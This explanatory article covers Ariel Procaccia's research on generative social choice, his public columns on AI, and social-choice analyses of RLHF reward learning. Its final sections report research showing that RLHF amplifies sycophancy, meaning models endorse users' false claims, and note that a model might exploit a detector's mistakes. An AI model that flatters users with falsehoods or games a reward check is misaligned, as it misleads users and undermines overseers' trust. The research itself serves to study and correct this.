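*Generative Social Choice* (2023), which Procaccia wrote with Sara Fish and five others and which the *Journal of the ACM* published in 2026, gives both problems to a language model. The task is to sum up a large number of free-form opinions in a few statements that represent the population. The process puts two kinds of question to the model:

- **Discriminative query:** given one participant's survey answers and a statement, how satisfied would that participant be with it?
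- **Generative query:** given a group of participants and a number *r*, which statement would make the *r*th most satisfied member of the group as satisfied as possible?

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. The process first searches for the statement that maximises the satisfaction of the 20th most satisfied person. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

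The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. In this example, it rules out a group of 20 people who would all be satisfied to some level, say 6 out of 7, with a statement missing from the list, while each is below that level with the statement they got. To prove this, suppose such a group exists, and consider the first round in which any of its members received a statement. All 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they agree on, and the 20th most satisfied person would have been at level 6 or higher. The statement it did write must have done at least as well, so everyone who received it was at level 6 or higher. That includes a member of the group, which contradicts the assumption that all its members were below that level.

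"Balanced" means that each statement can stand for only 20 people. Ordinary justified representation, an axiom from committee elections, has no such limit, so a list can satisfy it by giving a bloc of 80 people one statement and the remaining 20 people the other four. Under the balanced version, 60 members of the bloc would be left with statements they dislike, and they could object. The guarantee doesn't help someone whose view too few others share, which is unavoidable with five statements.

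The theorem assumes that the language model answers both kinds of question perfectly. Real models don't, so the team also tested the method empirically. They surveyed people about how far chatbots should adapt to their users and produced a list of five statements. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the list. This is a good result, but the topic is less divisive than abortion, and the figure alone cannot separate the effect of the proportional method from the effect of a model that writes agreeable sentences.

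In the follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia narrowed the gap between the theorem and practice. They proved guarantees that hold when the model's answers are only approximately right, and they limited the total length of the list so that one long statement can be weighed against several short ones. They tested their system, PROSE, which works from unstructured text, on proposals for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. These guarantees are still only as good as the estimate of the model's error. If a model consistently misreads people who write little or express themselves unusually, the process will underrepresent them with no sign that anything is wrong.

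### Public views on AI

Procaccia began writing a column for Bloomberg Opinion in January 2019. The first piece was about technology companies hiring AI professors. In a post on his website titled *Bloomberg Opinion*, Procaccia (2019) described this as a "tragedy of the commons" in AI research, where each user gains by taking from a shared resource until little is left for anyone. The journalist Cade Metz (2019) quoted the column's central question: if industry keeps hiring leading scholars, "who will train the next generation of innovators in artificial intelligence?" Metz was reporting on a study that gave the worry some support, in which a significant increase in departing professors at a given university had cut the number of AI entrepreneurs by 13%. Carnegie Mellon, where Procaccia then worked, had lost 17 tenured professors to industry.

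Procaccia has since become a visiting researcher at Meta, but he kept his Harvard chair and still teaches there. His Meta position therefore does not contradict the passage Metz quoted, which is about universities losing their teachers.

His next column on AI, *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms* (Procaccia, 2019), was more favorable to the companies. He disputed the idea that AI specialists care more about algorithms than about people. He divided the work on bias into defining fairness mathematically and putting the definitions into practice, which is also how he describes his own research. As evidence that researchers were addressing bias, he cited two new conferences on ethical AI, which had together received more than 400 papers, and a leading machine learning conference in 2018, where two of the five prize-winning papers were about fairness. He had helped design Carnegie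 Mellon's bachelor's degree in AI, which requires an ethics course.

He conceded that all this would be futile without "massive regulation" if the large companies had an interest in keeping things as they were. He was optimistic that they did not, because companies want to avoid bad publicity and unhappy employees, and many of the experts who shape their AI policy are former academics who share the research community's principles. So the movement of professors into industry, which had worried him in January, was by March also a reason for hope. The two views are compatible, but there is little evidence for the second, since papers and prizes show that researchers care about fairness, not what a company does when fairness costs money.

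Procaccia was more guarded about the technical side when BloombergQuint's *Even Robot Recruiters Are Biased* quoted him on hiring software. He said that researchers had produced so many definitions of fairness that it was unclear how to choose among them, and that removing bias seemed to make an algorithm somewhat less effective.

He also made his clearest statement on catastrophic risk in the March column. After autonomous weapons, the future of work and the use of AI by repressive regimes, he listed a superintelligent system that does not have humanity's interests at heart, which he said was "becoming a credible possibility". He believed the AI community could meet these challenges because the good of humanity would always be its overriding priority. He offered no argument beyond this assurance about researchers' intentions. The people most worried about superintelligence mostly accept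 that researchers mean well, but doubt that anyone knows how to control such a system.

In July, Procaccia (2019) addressed AI hype in *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*. He was responding to an article by a former employee of Dynamic Yield, which McDonald's had bought for $300 million, who claimed that the company's supposedly AI-powered product had nothing to do with AI. Procaccia agreed that misleading marketing was common but defended the term "AI", which has always covered a wide range of techniques. A*, one of the field's most important algorithms, finds paths for robots and solutions to puzzles, and it chooses each step by adding two numbers. He advised investors and journalists to ignore the label and ask how a start-up's technology fits into the field. He also wrote that AI was still far from its founders' 1956 vision, which included machines that use language, a technology he was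 working on four years later.

In a March 2020 *Washington Post* op-ed, Procaccia argued that researchers should apply AI's success at recreational games to real strategic interactions, according to his own summary in *Op-ed about AI and games in the Washington Post* (Procaccia, 2020).

By 2026, Procaccia's public statements on AI were mostly about democracy. At the end of the spring lecture, he told students that generative AI offers new building blocks for democratic systems, and that people can use it to subvert democratic processes or, if they use it responsibly, to revitalise democracy.

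## Training language models as a form of voting

### From comparisons to a Borda count

In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* depends only on the two rewards, *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*):

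P(*y* preferred to *z*) = exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*z*)))

An annotator is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal rewards, and has a 73% chance of choosing a response whose reward is one point higher than the other's. Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely.

The formula describes a single person who sometimes wavers. That is reasonable if there is a right answer that annotators occasionally miss, but they may also disagree because they want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Procaccia co-wrote, argues that fitting one reward model in that case amounts to choosing a voting rule. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues made a similar argument in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human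 Feedback*. The survey covers only one part of alignment, how to aggregate feedback. Even a perfect voting rule would not ensure that the trained model pursues the resulting objective, or stop it from deceiving its developers.

Developers have in effect chosen a rule close to the Borda count. If they had unlimited comparisons and could set each response's reward independently, the rewards would rank responses by their average win rate, the share of annotators who prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, every response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise a small change to that response's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

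This result is much older than Procaccia's work on alignment. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players. Lowell Bruce Anderson and others stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later restated it for RLHF.

Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. That may suit a product meant for everybody, though critics complain that the rule favours blandness. The last step of training then magnifies the advantage of responses that the rule ranks higher. In an idealised version, this step multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*β* × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *β* measures how hard developers optimise. If *β* is 10, a reward lead of 0.1 over a rival multiplies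 a response's odds against that rival by 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

Borda can also pass over a response that beats every rival in a majority vote, which many theorists consider a serious defect. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF still works well because most data sets contain only one label per comparison. One of the two responses then wins outright, and ranking by win rate becomes the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. A response that beats every rival therefore ranks first. If several annotators label the same pair, developers can get the same guarantee by taking a majority vote before they fit the rewards.

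But with one label per comparison, the "majority" is a single annotator. If the population splits 60–40 between two responses, a randomly chosen annotator picks the less popular one 40% of the time, and the Copeland rule counts that as a full win for it. A simpler explanation is that RLHF has done well mainly on tasks where annotators largely agree, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note. On such tasks, any sensible voting rule gives much the same answer.

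Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Nash learning from human feedback has the best worst-case distortion of any method. It looks for a model whose responses do at least as well as any rival model's when the two are compared. RLHF can do exponentially worse. But Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, found in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is nearly optimal for the average user when the compared responses resemble the language model's own output. Its loss is moderate unless the responses differ extremely from that output.

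### When everyone prefers the same response

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warned that differences between elections and reward learning "prevent well-known technical results in social choice from immediately applying to RLHF". The warning is justified. One difference is that reward learning must score responses that nobody has compared, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) built this into the theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

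Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Some developers build reward models this way, freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training only a final layer on top. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always satisfies unanimity, but Ge and colleagues proved that a fit restricted to these rewards can violate it.

One can read the abstract features in their counterexample as length and politeness, measured relative to response c. Suppose 60% of annotators like length and politeness equally, while the other 40% want short answers and do not care about politeness.

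| Response | Length | Politeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward, up to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.01 |

Consider a, b and c first. Every comparison among them splits 60–40, so the best fit spaces their rewards evenly. Length alone does this, and any weight on politeness would spoil it because a and b are equally polite. The fitted reward therefore ignores politeness. Response d is a slightly shorter and politer version of c, which everybody prefers to c, yet it gets a lower reward because it is shorter. (Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of the other responses, so that d barely disturbs the fit.)

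The fit can rank c above d despite the unanimous preference for d because the two are so similar. Any reasonable weights predict a nearly even split between them, so getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit and would do little harm in practice. The example shows that the usual method doesn't guarantee agreement with a unanimous preference, but not how often or by how much real reward models depart from a consensus.

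As an alternative, Ge and colleagues propose a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which builds the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses in order of how many majority votes they win, and picks the first one that a linear reward can put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a consistent one exists and a linear reward can express it. The check for unanimous preferences is necessary because Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule can satisfy unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. The guarantee that the rule respects unanimous preferences assumes that a linear reward could express each annotator's own ranking.

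This procedure is very different from the way developers train reward models, by minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, therefore asked whether a more flexible reward model or better data could fix the usual approach. Flexibility alone does not guarantee unanimity, which can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

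Better data can restore unanimity, at least in an idealised setting. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and the two responses in each pair are equally far apart. In the example, this would stop comparisons along the length axis from outweighing the one between c and d. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

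Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though large groups rarely agree on anything, because the "voters" can be a few written principles rather than people. Developers might judge responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, for example. A violation of unanimity would then mean that a response can earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

Developers cannot easily arrange real comparisons so evenly. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead use the data as collected and add a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that a linear reward gets wrong. On one real data set with individual annotators' labels, this produced 16.12% fewer total violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is modest, and the total combines overruled majorities with overruled unanimous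 preferences, which are more troubling.

### Near-copies of the same answer

Borda has another weakness that matters more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose ten annotators rank three responses. Four rank them A-B-C, one B-A-C, three B-C-A and two C-A-B. A beats B by six to four and ties with C, while B beats C by eight to two. B has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives it the highest reward. Now add two paraphrases of B, with annotators evenly split between any two of the three versions:

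| Average win rate against the other responses | A | B (each version) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Two near-copies of B added | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Same, with the versions of B sharing one answer's weight | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.35 |

In the second row A overtakes B, though nobody has changed their mind. Each copy of B gives A another win, while B only ties with its copies. The number of copies often has nothing to do with human preferences, because a language model usually writes the candidate responses and tends to produce the same few answers in different words.

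Conitzer and colleagues pointed out this problem in their position paper. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) turned it into a formal requirement in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. If a new response is similar enough to an existing one, the two must get almost the same reward, and the rewards of all existing responses must hardly change. They proved that standard reward learning does not meet this requirement.

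Their remedy is to weight responses by how distinctive they are. An embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture a text's content, represents each response as a point in space. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. A near-copy takes its share mostly from the original, so the other weights barely change, as in the third row of the table. Procaccia and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit with these weights meets their requirement.

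Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weights on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weights, the rewards barely changed. This shows that the remedy can work on real text, but the researchers constructed the data to bring out the problem, and they say that ordinary answers to the prompt might be more evenly balanced. It is unknown how often near-copies distort the reward models of actual chatbots.

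The weights also depend on the chosen measure of similarity, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues acknowledge. If an embedding puts "take the medicine" close to "do not take the medicine", the two answers will share a weight although they mean opposite things. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that annotators value nearby responses about equally. Developers no longer have to find duplicate responses, but they have to choose the measure that determines which responses count as duplicates.

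### Keeping several reward models

A better voting rule still produces one winner, and sometimes it may be better to preserve the disagreement. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a small weighted collection. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should rank it higher. They call this property pairwise calibration and measure departures from it by the average squared error. A single reward model can only put 0% or 100% of the weight on the preferred response, so its error on this comparison is at least 0.3² = 0.09.

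The collection can be small no matter how many annotators there are, for the same reason that an opinion poll can be. If one could pick *k* annotators at random and copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4*k*), or 0.01 with 25 reward models. But nobody observes annotators' full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even for a single prompt.

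In practice, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train the reward models one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four data sets, three with human annotators and one with model-based scores. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were often enough to beat the best possible single one, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison is based only on how each reward model orders two responses. A Bradley–Terry model also predicts what share of voters prefers each response, and it might match the votes better if that were measured, but a language model trained on it would still be optimized for a single set of scores.

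Developers can train a separate language model on each reward model. They can then show users several answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request. However, these models do not correspond to real groups. If half the annotators prefer the cautious answer to one prompt and half prefer the blunt answer to another, developers cannot tell from the percentages whether they are the same people. Faithful representation also has a drawback when some views are extreme. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show that developers can remove the reward models furthest from the population's preferences without losing much calibration, and they accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer may be better than any mixture.

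### When annotators reward agreement

Besides disagreeing, annotators may share a bias, which a better voting rule would not correct. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied one such bias, a preference for responses that agree with what the user believes.

Suppose a language model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores endorsements one point higher than corrections. In an idealised version of training, the rate rises to 40% with *β* = 1 and to 65% with *β* = 2. When rewards vary within each group, the new rate depends on each group's average of exp(*β* × reward). Under strong optimisation, a few endorsements with very high rewards can raise the rate even if corrections have a higher average reward. If the model never endorses the claim before training, the rate stays at zero.

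To see how common such a gap is, the team took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

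They then sampled several natural responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts, but a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

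Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false claim. In the example with equal gaps, a penalty of one point brings the rate back to 20%. They proved that no other policy that avoids the increase stays closer to the result of ordinary RLHF, but they did not test the correction in training. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, which is hard when users only hint at what they believe. A language model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

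This research exposes a limit of the axioms. If every annotator prefers a flattering falsehood to a correction, unanimity requires the falsehood to rank higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that preferences are the wrong target, and that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people concerned would have to negotiate. The sycophancy results support the first part of this argument, at least on questions that have a factual answer. But people will disagree about standards too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles. Somebody still has to combine different views into one list and decide what to do when two principles conflict.
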